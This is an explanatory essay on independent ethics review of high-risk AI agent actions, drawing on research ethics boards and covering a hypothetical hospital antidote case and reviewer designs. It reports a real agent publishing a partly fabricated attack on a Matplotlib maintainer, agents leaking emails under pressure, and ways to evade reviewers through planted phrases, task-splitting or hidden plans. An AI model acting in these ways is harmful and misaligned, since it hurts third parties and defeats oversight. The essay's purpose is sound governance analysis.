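# Independent ethics review of high-risk actions by AI agents

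## What the proposal is and how a research ethics board works

Independent ethics review of high-risk actions is a proposal for governing AI agents, which are software systems that act on people's behalf. A reviewer with no stake in the result would have to approve any action that could do serious harm before an agent took it. The model comes from medicine and the social sciences, where a committee called a research ethics board must approve research on human beings before it starts. In the United States, such a committee is called an institutional review board (IRB).

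An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. For example, it can send an email to a supplier as well as draft it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, and agents, which can plan and act without a person stepping in. According to the trade site TechInformed, agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote the document.

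There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it chooses its own steps. An agent that can only read a hospital's purchasing records may mislead the person who relies on its summary, but it would need write permission to cancel an order. A "computer use" agent can act on more systems because it works a computer and browser as a person would, without a purpose-built connection to each system it changes.

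The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent acts on. A third party is anyone the action affects other than the principal and the agent. An action is high-risk if its harm could be severe, could be hard to reverse, or could fall on third parties. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a paper on authorising agent actions, lists some likely candidates: starting financial operations, changing production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on), deploying software, disclosing protected information and operating physical devices. The third-party condition would also cover an email that turns down a job applicant, so any working scheme would need a threshold.

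Under the proposal, the agent works as usual until it reaches a high-risk action. It then drafts the action in full, including the recipient, the amount or the record it would delete, and the software around the agent holds the draft instead of running it. The draft goes to a disinterested reviewer, who neither gains nor loses by the decision and does not answer to the principal for it. The reviewer approves, amends or refuses the action, and only an approved action runs. The principal cannot override a refusal.

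### The pharmacy example

A hospital pharmacy manager tells an AI agent to stop paying for unused stock. The agent searches the purchasing records, finds an antidote the hospital has not dispensed for years, and proposes to cancel the standing order. If the software asks the manager to confirm, she may well say yes, because the cancellation saves money and is what she asked for. The last vials later expire, and the hospital has no antidote when a poisoned patient arrives.

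In this story, the agent followed its instruction, the manager consented, and nobody lied or broke into anything. But the risk falls on patients, whom nobody asked and nobody could have named in advance. The case for outside review depends on whether the manager's consent should be enough.

The mistake is easy to make. Stocking antidotes is "almost an afterthought at many hospitals", according to Relias Media's *Stocking emergency medications*, in which the hospital pharmacist Nancy Jordan explains that many of these drugs treat relatively uncommon conditions. Purchasing records should therefore show low use even for necessary antidotes, and an agent that treats low use as waste will misjudge these drugs. In *Expert Consensus Guidelines for Stocking of Antidotes in Hospitals*, Dart, Goldfrank and colleagues brought together specialists in toxicology, emergency medicine, pharmacy, hospital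 administration and other fields, who recommended how much of each antidote to stock and how quickly it should be available. A reviewer who knew of that guidance would have a good chance of catching the error, but one trained in moral philosophy with no knowledge of poisons might miss it.

The example also shows that reversibility can change with time. While the old stock lasts, anyone can undo the cancellation by placing a new order. Once the stock is gone and a patient needs the drug within the hour, a new order comes too late, even though the agent has done nothing further.

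### Research ethics boards

Starting in 1932, the US Public Health Service studied several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them they had the disease, and withheld penicillin from them even after it became the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required a board to review federally funded research on human subjects and created a commission to set out ethical principles for such research. The commission published these principles in 1979 as the Belmont Report.

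The US rules are now in Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). They are usually called the Common Rule because federal agencies adopted a shared version in 1991, which they revised in 2017. The revision aimed to make the rules easier on investigators as well as to protect subjects. The full title of *Human Subjects Research Protections* (2011), an early notice from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pairs better protection of subjects with "reducing burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators". The rules may change again. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reported that HHS had given notice of a forthcoming rule on what counts as undue influence over vulnerable subjects.

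These rules cover only research involving human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. The antidote cancellation meets neither definition. A hospital's IRB would review a trial of the antidote, but it has no authority over whether the hospital keeps the antidote in stock.

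Current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one member must have mainly scientific concerns and at least one mainly nonscientific concerns. HHS guidance classifies members by how their training, background and occupation would incline them to view scientific work. At least one member must have no affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who has one. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board may also invite outside experts, who do not vote.

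US law allows most members of an institutional review board (IRB) to work for the institution whose research they judge. On a board of five, the smallest allowed, four members may do so. A full-board meeting needs a majority of the members, including at least one nonscientist, and a study passes if a majority of those present approve it. A five-member board can therefore meet with three members and approve a study with two votes. Some low-risk research is exempt, and some goes to a single reviewer in an expedited procedure. A reviewer of agent actions who had no tie to the principal would be more independent than US law requires most IRB members to be.

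The board may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets all of these requirements. Investigators must have minimised the risks to subjects through sound design and, where appropriate, by using procedures that the subjects would undergo anyway for diagnosis or treatment. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Investigators must select subjects equitably. They must also seek and document informed consent, unless the board properly waives either step. Where appropriate, they must plan to monitor the data for safety and protect subjects' privacy. Studies of people who are vulnerable to coercion, such as children or prisoners, need additional safeguards.

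Several of these findings also apply to the pharmacy. A reviewer could ask whether there is a less risky way to save the money, such as a smaller standing order or a stock shared with a nearby hospital. The reviewer could also weigh the yearly saving against the chance of a death, and ask who would bear that risk. Near farmland, it might be workers who handle pesticides. But the reviewer could not rely on consent. In research, each subject normally has to agree even after the board approves a study, so a person who dislikes the odds can stay out. A future poisoning patient would have no chance to refuse, and the reviewer's judgment would have to make up for the missing consent.

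The two kinds of review also cover different harms. An IRB weighs risks to the subjects of a study, and the rules direct it to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy. Investigators must promptly report unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", so boards do learn of some harm to outsiders, but such harm is not among the general criteria for approval. Harm to outsiders is often the whole reason for concern about an agent's action, so the proposal can adopt the procedure of research ethics review more easily than its approval criteria.

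A board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond in person or in writing. Its minutes must record the votes, the basis for any refusal or required change, and a summary of the disputed issues. The board's decisions have force because the institution's own officials may not approve a study that the board has not approved, though they may reject one that it has. Even a university president who badly wants a grant cannot start the research without the board's approval. The proposed veto over agent actions would work the same way. The pharmacy manager could still drop a cancellation that the reviewer had approved, but she could not go ahead with one that the reviewer had refused.

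The board continues to oversee a study after approving it. Investigators must follow the approved plan, or protocol, and get the board's agreement before changing it, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. If the research needs full-board review, the board must review it again at least once a year, or more often if the degree of risk calls for it. These reviews are generally no longer required once the only work left is analyzing data or collecting routine clinical follow-up data. The board may observe the research or send someone to observe it. It must also have a procedure for deciding which projects need a source other than the investigators to confirm that nothing material has changed. The board can suspend or end its approval if a study departs from the board's requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

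### Approving a system, a class of tasks or a single action

People who call for "approval" of AI may mean any of three decisions. One is whether to release an AI system. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025), a comment in *Nature*, calls for industry-wide systems to certify the safety of agents before deployment. Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas likewise look to IRBs and the FDA for a way to regulate AI, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026). They apply the IRB precedent to the governance of a fast-changing technology, while the proposal described here applies it to the actions of AI agents.

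An organisation can also approve a class of tasks. The hospital might let its agent cancel standing orders for any item that nobody has used in twelve months. Or someone can approve a single action, such as cancelling the standing order for a particular drug at that hospital. IMDA treats the three decisions as separate steps, and advises on choosing suitable uses for agents, testing agents before deployment, and requiring human approval at significant checkpoints while they work.

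The pharmacy case could pass the first two checks and fail only the last. Testers might find that the purchasing agent is accurate and does what its users ask. The twelve-month rule looks sensible, and it covers the antidote. An exception for emergency drugs would solve the problem, but only if someone thought of it when writing the rule. A reviewer of the single action needs less foresight, because they would see the name of the drug.

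Research ethics boards are an imperfect precedent for reviewing single actions, because they approve plans. A drug trial protocol may cover hundreds of injections over several years, and the board doesn't review each one. This is closer to approving a class of tasks for an AI agent. Review of single actions would be finer-grained and would have to happen far more often, and IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". The proposal addresses this by limiting review to high-risk actions, and how well that works depends on how many actions meet the definition of high-risk.

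Single-action approval also has a technical weakness that a yearly protocol review largely avoids. An agent builds an action in stages, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* points out that the final version may differ materially from the request or plan behind it. Evidence may expire in the meantime, a policy may change, or the approval may cover an earlier version of the action. Suppose the reviewer agrees to cut the antidote order from ten vials to four, but the agent then goes through the budget again and submits a cancellation. The reviewer approved only the smaller order. Research rules deal with the same problem by requiring investigators to get changes approved before making them. Software would need to tie each approval to the exact action that runs.

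### Existing relatives of the proposed reviewer

Nobody appears to have set up the proposed kind of body to review individual agent actions. Similar arrangements exist, but each lacks at least one essential part.

The most familiar check is the approval prompt, which an agent's software shows to the user before an action runs. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. However, the person who approves the action is usually the principal or someone who works for the principal. At the hospital, the prompt would go to the pharmacy manager.

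Some products replace much of this prompting with an automated reviewer, a separate AI model or model call that approves or blocks the agent's proposed action. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from the software vendor Unless, describes one in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, where automatic mode has become the default. The reviewer looks for dangerous commands and can block individual actions, but Anthropic supplies both the agent and the reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in how often actions are blocked.

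Two proposed designs come closer. Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, describes an outside authority that would allow an agent's critical operation, deny it, or defer it to human reviewers. The document is one author's Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards. It expired in July 2026 and was never a standard. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) would let an irreversible action run only after independent authorities had each vouched for one of its preconditions and the results had been evaluated under a fixed policy. The paper comes with a proof-of-concept implementation. At the hospital, one authority might confirm that the manager controls the budget and another that enough antidote would remain in reach. The second check would catch the error, but only if someone had listed that condition beforehand.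 The design gives no one the job of asking whether an action that meets every condition is still a bad idea.

The hospital may already have people who could ask that question. Many hospitals have a pharmacy and therapeutics committee, in which clinicians and pharmacists decide which drugs the hospital should offer. But the committee handles the list of drugs, not purchase orders, so it might never see a cancellation that an agent enters in the purchasing system.

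## The argument for a reviewer who is not the principal

When the pharmacy manager approves the cancellation of the antidote order, nobody else has agreed to it. The argument for asking an outsider as well has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Principals often cannot foresee what an instruction to an agent will lead to.
2. Consent authorises little of what the person giving it could not foresee.
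3. Many of the possible harms fall on people who never consented.
4. The principal gains from the action, and so is likely to judge its risk with a bias.
5. Therefore, someone other than the principal should judge whether the risk is acceptable.

The argument can still hold when one of its premises fails in a particular case. A manager who fully foresees the danger still cannot consent for future patients, and still saves money by approving the action.

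### Testing the premises on the antidote order

An instruction to an agent always leaves something out. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, points out that in any complex setting it is impractical, if not impossible, to list every acceptable behaviour or constraint. The law handles this for human agents through implied authority. An assistant told to send a document overnight may choose the courier, because that is a reasonable reading of the task. Software can misjudge such limits, and the paper cites a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an underlying change in which the person specifies the ends and the system chooses the means. The manager asked the agent to stop paying for unused stock, and she could hardly have guessed which orders it would pick.

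The pharmacy manager is better placed to foresee the consequences once the agent has drafted the cancellation and she can see the name of the drug. She may well know what the drug is for, but whether she thinks about it probably depends on how carefully she reads and whether the antidote is one line in a list of eighty. The premise about foresight therefore holds when she gives the instruction, but only partly when she gives final approval.

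Research law on consent is a little more permissive than the argument might suggest. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires investigators to describe "reasonably foreseeable" risks to each subject and, where appropriate, to add that a treatment may carry risks nobody can yet foresee. A subject can therefore accept some unknown risks, provided they know they are doing so. The rules also allow "broad consent" to storing and later reusing personal data and tissue samples, but the description must be full enough for a reasonable person to expect the kinds of research the consent would permit. An instruction to an agent is similarly open-ended, but a reasonable person who asks a hospital agent to stop paying for unused stock would not expect that to permit letting an antidote run out.

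The manager may still have to answer for the result. Under US agency law, as Cheong and colleagues summarise it, a principal bears the consequences of what a human agent does within their authority, including judgment calls the principal would not have made. But a principal can be responsible for an outcome without having consented to it, and the argument for outside review concerns only consent.

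The premise about third parties fits the pharmacy case best. The patient who needs the antidote has no part in the exchange between the manager and the agent. Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists have mostly studied the user and the agent and neglected the outsiders an agent deals with, whereas agency law has always had rules for them. But the premise alone is not enough to justify review, because every driver puts pedestrians at risk without their consent and nobody approves each trip in advance. The antidote order is a better candidate for review than a car trip because the possible harm is death and the people at risk cannot know about it or protect themselves.

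The manager may be biased because the saving appears in her budget this year, while the harm may fall on a stranger several years later. She can be honest and still find the saving more vivid. She also has reasons to be careful, including her conscience, her professional standing and the hospital's exposure to a lawsuit. Some managers in her position would err the other way and keep too much stock. The premise about bias describes a tendency, and its strength will vary with the principal and the action.

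Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because it also requires that the outsider would judge better than the principal. An outsider may foresee less than a manager who knows the hospital. The argument therefore supports a reviewer who is informed as well as disinterested, and only where the review would prevent enough harm to justify the delay and the harmless actions it would block by mistake.

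### How the roles map onto research

In *Institutional Review Boards for Artificial Intelligence?*, Moses (2021) proposed that any company should take a new AI product to a board modelled on an IRB before bringing it into use. The company's role is like that of the investigator in research, and the public's is like that of the subjects. When the reviewer assesses single actions, the principal takes the company's role.

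| Role | Research on human beings | Action by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | The investigator | The agent, on the principal's instruction |
| Who gains | The investigator, and sometimes the subject or society | The principal |
| Who consents | The subject | The principal |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly the subject | Third parties, the principal, or both |
| Who reviews it | A research ethics board | The proposed disinterested reviewer |

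In research, the subject consents and bears the risk, while someone else gains most directly. When an AI agent acts, its principal consents and gains, but the risk may fall on people who do neither. A principal who approves an agent's action is therefore more like an investigator approving her own study than a patient agreeing to join one, which is a reason to want an outside reviewer. The reviewer's mistakes also matter more here, because research subjects can still refuse after a study is approved, while people put at risk by an agent may not get that chance.

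The analogy also breaks down over which harms count. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), research boards leave aside the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, but this exclusion does not cover direct harm to bystanders. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, found nothing in the regulations that prohibits boards from considering such harm. It recommended that they do so when the risk exceeds the ordinary risks of daily life. One of its reasons was the Tuskegee study of men with syphilis. From 1975, the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result of the men's infections.

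SACHRP thought it useful to exclude long-range effects, and identified them by causal proximity, its term for how directly a harm stems from the research. If a subject exposed to an infection passes it to a relative at home, the harm is proximate and the board should consider it. The board's concern does not extend to harm that depends on a chain of events, such as an insurer refusing cover to families because of a study of a cluster of suicides.

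The death in the pharmacy example would probably be too remote to count under that test, because it requires the old vials to expire, someone to be poisoned, and the hospital to fail to borrow the drug in time. Yet this is the harm the proposed reviewer is supposed to catch. A reviewer of agent actions would have to weigh effects on outsiders further down the chain than a research board does, and would need another way to limit which effects to consider. A reviewer who also had to consider what the cancellation might do to the antidote's manufacturer would never finish, and research boards already face complaints of "mission creep" with a much narrower task. SACHRP's remaining measures of risk, which are probability, magnitude and foreseeability, would partly set that limit. The death is unlikely in any one year, but it is severe, and a toxicologist could foresee it.

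### The Matplotlib case

The pharmacy example is invented, but in February 2026 an agent harmed a real third party. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) gives the victim's account. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project required the involvement of a human who understood any new code. He had also written up the task as an easy way for new programmers to join the project.

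The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice, said he felt threatened by AI, and explained his decision as "insecurity, plain and simple". It made up some of the details. In a comment on the code request, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), the agent linked to the post and told Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting Matplotlib. A day later it posted an apology. *AI Agent Publicly Attacks Developer After Code Change Rejected*, published by the German technology site heise, quoted the agent's admission that "I crossed a line".

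The apology did not undo the damage. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The dispute was also pointless, because the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having.

The person who ran the agent eventually came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for another six days. The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming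 God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

Nobody has confirmed the operator's story. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an agent. His forensic work supports the first explanation without settling it. He found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in.

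A reviewer who saw the draft before publication would have had enough reason to refuse it, or at least to demand the removal of everything except the argument about the code. The post named a private individual, guessed at his psychology, and was about to go on the public internet. But the reviewer would have needed the discussion on the code request to learn that some of the post's details were false, or that the project had set the task aside for newcomers.

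It is less clear whether the draft would have reached a reviewer. The operator had told the agent to blog often, so a rule that treated blog posts as routine would have let this one through. The rule would have had to single out posts that accuse a named person. Someone would also have had to make the operator use a reviewer. Shambaugh notes that no company runs these agents centrally and can shut them down. An operator who answers "dont ask me" is unlikely to add a reviewer voluntarily.

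The case supports some of the premises better than others. Shambaugh was a third party who had not consented, and the operator's instructions did not mention attacking anyone. But there is little sign that the operator weighed the risk and misjudged it out of self-interest. If the operator's account is true, they never considered the risk, and an ordinary approval prompt might have been enough, provided they read it. If the operator directed the attack, a prompt would have been useless and only an outsider with a veto could have stopped it.

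This is also a single incident, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do such things. In a November social media post, J. Nathan Matias (2026) cited it and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

### Objections and replies

Sometimes only the principal is at risk, as when a man tells his agent to put his savings into a single volatile stock. The premise about third parties does not apply here, and an outsider who forbids the purchase is being paternalistic. Research boards do overrule consenting adults in a sense, because the HHS text requires reasonable risk in addition to informed consent. But a research subject is responding to a request, often from someone with a career interest in the answer. The investor is pursuing his own plan and has good reason to care about his losses.

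The best reply is to concede most of the point. If the investor has not understood the risk, a clear warning or a day's delay deals with that and leaves him the decision. The binding veto would then apply only where others could be seriously hurt. That is narrower than the usual definition of a high-risk action, which includes severe or irreversible harm to the principal alone. The line would still be hard to draw in some cases, such as when the investor has children who depend on the savings.

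Another objection is that a reviewer dilutes responsibility. The manager can say that the reviewer approved the cancellation, the reviewer can say that the manager asked for it, and both may take less care than either would alone. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the military use of AI research, where responsibility is spread over researchers, universities, funders and buyers, so nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop a harmful use. The paper adds that ethics review without power can make things worse, because people come to think that doing the paperwork fulfills their duty.

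Sahoo and colleagues propose a binding veto, which they illustrate with a small model. With *n* actors in a chain and a probability *α* of coordination per actor, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*^(*n*−1)/*n*. Six actors and an *α* of 0.95 give about 13 percent. With a veto, they set the share to 100 percent, so the model assumes the benefit and cannot be evidence for it. The reasoning for a veto is still sensible, though incomplete. A reviewer who can refuse has a definite duty to refuse bad actions, while one who can only advise is one more person to blame. But a veto does not settle who answers for an action that the reviewer wrongly approved. The natural rule is that the principal stays liable for requesting the action and the reviewer must justify the approval on the record. Principals might still grow careless once they know that someone else is checking.

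Review also exposes the principal's affairs. An agent's drafts may contain salaries, medical details or a dispute with a business partner, and the principal may not want a stranger to read them. A store of such drafts would also be an attractive target. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, containing bank details, medical records and Social Security numbers, after someone other than the owner made a request sound urgent. The tests show how much sensitive material an agent can hold, which is a reason to limit outside review, but a reviewer might also have blocked the disclosure.

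The intrusion can be small when the reviewer needs few facts. To judge the antidote order, a reviewer needs the name of the drug, the stock in hand, the expiry date and the nearest alternative supply, but not patients' names or the manager's correspondence. Other actions are harder to review with so little information. Someone reviewing an accusation against a business partner would need to see the evidence for it, and the more the principal withholds, the less weight the approval deserves.

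A final objection is that liability after the fact is enough. A principal who expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and nobody has to wait for a review. Cheong and colleagues reply that the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. They add that causation is hard to trace when model trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape the same behaviour, and that the rule making employers liable for their employees' wrongs is a poor fit. These are problems with suing the agent or the companies behind it, and they matter less when the principal is a hospital that is insured and easy to find.

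Even a lawsuit against a hospital comes after the patient has died, and the family would first have to discover that the pharmacy had cancelled an order years earlier. In the Matplotlib case, there was nobody to sue while the operator stayed hidden, which is why Shambaugh called for both operator liability and rules to make agents traceable to their owners. These measures would weaken the case for prior review of harms that money can repair. They would weaken it much less for harms that are irreversible or that a principal could not afford to pay for.

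### Schiavi's alternative: a named owner

Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care physician and part-time bioethicist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, would put a named person in charge of each agent instead of adding an outside reviewer. He set out this view in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (Undark, March 2026), where he argued mainly against legal personhood for AI systems. He thinks personhood would allow "responsibility laundering", where people blame the agent for what they set it up to do. An agent can simulate regret, he argues, but it cannot truly apologise, bear a punishment or repair the damage.

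His scheme, "authorized agency", has four parts. An authority envelope sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data and under what constraints. Permission to "use email" would be too vague, so the envelope would name the kinds of message, the recipients, the purposes, and the conditions under which the agent must stop or check with its owner. A "human-of-record", whose name is public, authorises the envelope and answers for the agent even if the agent acts outside it. That person has interrupt authority, an absolute right to pause or disable the agent. An answerability chain lets others trace any action back to the person who authorised it.

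This takes less work than outside review, because nobody has to examine each action, and it directly addresses the worry about diluted responsibility. It might well have helped Shambaugh. An envelope could have let the agent write about its code but not about named people, and he would have known whom to contact. Interrupt authority would have added less, because the operator could already have switched the agent off but left it running for six days after the attack. Naming the operator publicly would have made the most difference, since an operator whose own reputation was at stake might have paid more attention.

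But at the pharmacy, the human-of-record would probably be the manager. She would write the envelope, and "cancel standing orders for items unused for twelve months" would look as reasonable to her as it did before. If the agent had doubts about the antidote, it would refer the question to her, and her budget benefits from the cancellation. Undark's version of the scheme makes it clear who must answer for the death, and fear of being held responsible may make her more careful, but it doesn't give the power to refuse to anyone without a stake. The two approaches are compatible. A named owner could set the envelope and remain answerable for everything the agent does, while actions that could seriously harm outsiders went to a reviewer who did not share the owner's interest in them.

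## Designs on paper: who would review, and what would bind the agent

Schiavi's named owner answers for harm an agent causes, but outside review also needs a reviewer who can refuse an action and has no stake in it. That reviewer could be another AI model or a group of institutions that each vouch for one fact, and both of these designs deal with single actions. It could also be a committee that includes affected people or a licensed testing organisation, but those ideas come from proposals about other kinds of decision and need adapting. Any of these reviewers could follow a procedure from administrative law, which governs public agencies.

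### A fresh instance of an AI model

The cheapest reviewer is a second copy of the model that runs the agent. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it settles on a plan, and its later steps can build on an early mistake. A fresh instance of the model, given a description of the plan and a scripted set of questions, reviews the plan without that history.

In a version from 2023, the software prompts one instance to describe how the plan could fail and its worst possible side effect. It then prompts other instances to estimate how likely that side effect is if something unexpected happens, using several wordings of the question, and averages the answers. If the estimated severity and likelihood exceed set thresholds, the agent must revise the plan to take the danger into account, or the software consults a person. A developer can also prevent the user from overriding a refusal.

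The review takes a handful of model calls, so the agent would wait seconds or minutes. Developers have their own reason to build it, because the same reviewer can check whether the plan will work. They can also have it check what the agent stores in memory and the subgoals it sets itself, such as hiding a plan from the people in charge. Some developers may train the model to seek review instead of scripting the step. A refusal is then harder to enforce, because the model may carry on despite a message telling it to do something else, whereas software can hold back a drafted payment.

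Phrases such as "this very safe plan" in the plan's description may sway the reviewer, whether the agent wrote them or an attacker planted them. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent's model may also share its blind spots. The developer will be tempted to trim a review that costs too much or blocks too many plans. This reviewer has no budget to protect, but whoever runs the agent usually writes the reviewer's questions and sets its thresholds. A hospital that found the refusals annoying could raise the thresholds until the refusals stopped.

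A small experiment suggests that a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session than in a second review in the original session, but nobody has shown that a fresh session beats a single review in the original one. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under several conditions. Song scored each review by combining the share of planted errors it found with the share of its findings that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session and 27.1 percent for a single review there. The gap between the fresh session and the single review is small enough to be chance. Song had first reported a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew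 the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be trusted.

The fresh reviewers found only 27 percent of the planted errors. They did worst on errors of context, which are flaws that matter because of where the work will be used, and caught 13 percent of those. Cancelling an antidote order is an error of this kind. The order itself contains no mistake, and a reviewer has to know what the drug is for and who else stocks it. Giving fresh reviewers the original instructions did not help; those who had them caught 9 percent. Song tested documents and code, not actions, and newer models may do better. However, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that none of ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, could reliably distinguish correct from incorrect code written by other models.

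### Institutions that each certify a fact

*Governing Actions, Not Agents*, by Jakob Salfeld-Nebgen, starts from the way society already controls powerful professionals. A doctor's prescription for a controlled drug takes effect only if the doctor has a valid licence, the patient has a record and a check for drug interactions comes back clear. Nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning. Under the design, an agent could likewise plan without supervision, but it would hold no credentials for carrying out designated high-risk actions.

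Salfeld-Nebgen illustrates the protocol with an AI clinical agent that decides a patient needs a controlled substance.

1. The agent declares to a central service, the hub, that it intends to prescribe. The hub issues a random identifier for this one request and lists the facts that someone must certify.
2. The agent takes the identifier to three separate services, which hold the patient's health record, check for drug interactions, and confirm the prescriber's licence with the DEA, the US agency that controls such drugs. Each service checks its own facts and returns an attestation, which is a signed statement containing the result, the identifier and an expiry time.
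3. The hub checks that every signature is genuine, that every identifier matches, that no attestation has expired and that none is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the certified facts, and refuses unless the rule permits the action.
4. If the rule permits it, the hub issues the prescription itself or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a log in which each entry is mathematically tied to the earlier ones, so that anyone who alters an old entry spoils those that follow.

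The agent carries the attestations but cannot forge or change them, because each service signs with a secret cryptographic key that the agent does not have. It also cannot reuse yesterday's interaction check, because that attestation carries the identifier of yesterday's request. This deals with the problem of an agent getting approval for one action and then running another.

In the example, the rule permits the prescription if the interaction check is clear, the licence is valid and covers the drug's legal category, and the patient is at least 18. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, an earlier approved action must also have released the medical records. The rule does not require that the patient need the drug, and it would block a prescription for a 17-year-old in severe pain. The rule is an illustration, and a hospital could add a condition about diagnosis or an exception for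 teenagers.

The agent may wait only seconds if a database certifies the fact, but days if a person does. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that gathering several attestations for each action is too burdensome for high-volume routine work, but leaves open which actions warrant it, a question that is part of sorting actions by risk. The hub also cannot verify that an attestation is true. It can confirm that the licensing service signed the statement, but if the service's records are wrong or someone has stolen its key, the hub will accept a false statement. A fact can also change between the check and the action, and a short expiry time makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

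### Certifying facts and judging an action

Certifying facts about an action means answering questions that somebody wrote down beforehand, as the interaction checker does with a prescription. An experienced pharmacist who reads the same prescription and phones the doctor because something looks odd is judging the action. She is deciding whether it should go ahead in light of whatever turns out to matter, including things that nobody listed.

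The advantages of certification are that the same facts always give the same answer, anyone can check the decision afterwards, and a flattering description of the plan makes no difference. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) presents a related design for similar reasons. No AI model helps apply its rules, which return "allow", "deny", or "escalate". If the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired, the result is "deny".

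Certification still depends on foresight, but the foresight must come from the person who writes the rule rather than the person who gives the instruction. This is probably an improvement, because the rule writer has more time, can consult specialists and can learn from past accidents.

Salfeld-Nebgen admits the clearest drawback of relying on fixed questions, which is that an agent can split a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. Suppose an agent sets out to stockpile an opioid for resale. It submits small prescriptions for twenty real patients, each with a clear interaction check and a valid licence behind it. The hub approves all twenty because no condition concerns the total or where the pills will go. A corrupt doctor can already do the same with formally valid prescriptions, but an agent could do it faster.

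Salfeld-Nebgen proposes adding human review of new or unusual patterns. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents, offers a partial technical solution. It requires the software to keep a record of an agent's earlier actions and make it available whenever the agent proposes another. A rule could then count the opioid prescriptions and stop the agent at the fifth. The software must also defer an action when it cannot confidently allow or deny it. But someone still has to recognise which combinations of actions are dangerous, and a record of one session would miss steps the agent takes in other sessions or hands to other agents.

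The two kinds of review can also work together. In Salfeld-Nebgen's other example, an agent must get certain facts certified before it can put new software into use, including that the code has at least two approvals. The hub treats these approvals as facts, although each one is a judgment. In the same way, a hospital could require an attestation that an outside toxicologist has approved the cancellation of an emergency drug. The toxicologist would decide whether the cancellation was wise, and the hub would confirm that she had signed for this particular order and that her approval had not expired. The protocol would then enforce a disinterested reviewer's decision, which may be its greatest value to the proposal.

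### A committee that includes the people at risk

Sahoo and colleagues designed their binding veto for universities doing research that armed forces or surveillance agencies might use. Their sample charter creates a committee of eight, with three faculty researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a legal expert. Committee members, other faculty and representatives of outside communities can all start a case. A veto requires five votes. The committee has 30 days to decide, and it must record its reasons and publish its decision. A researcher can appeal to a board that includes outside experts, and the committee reconsiders each veto every year.

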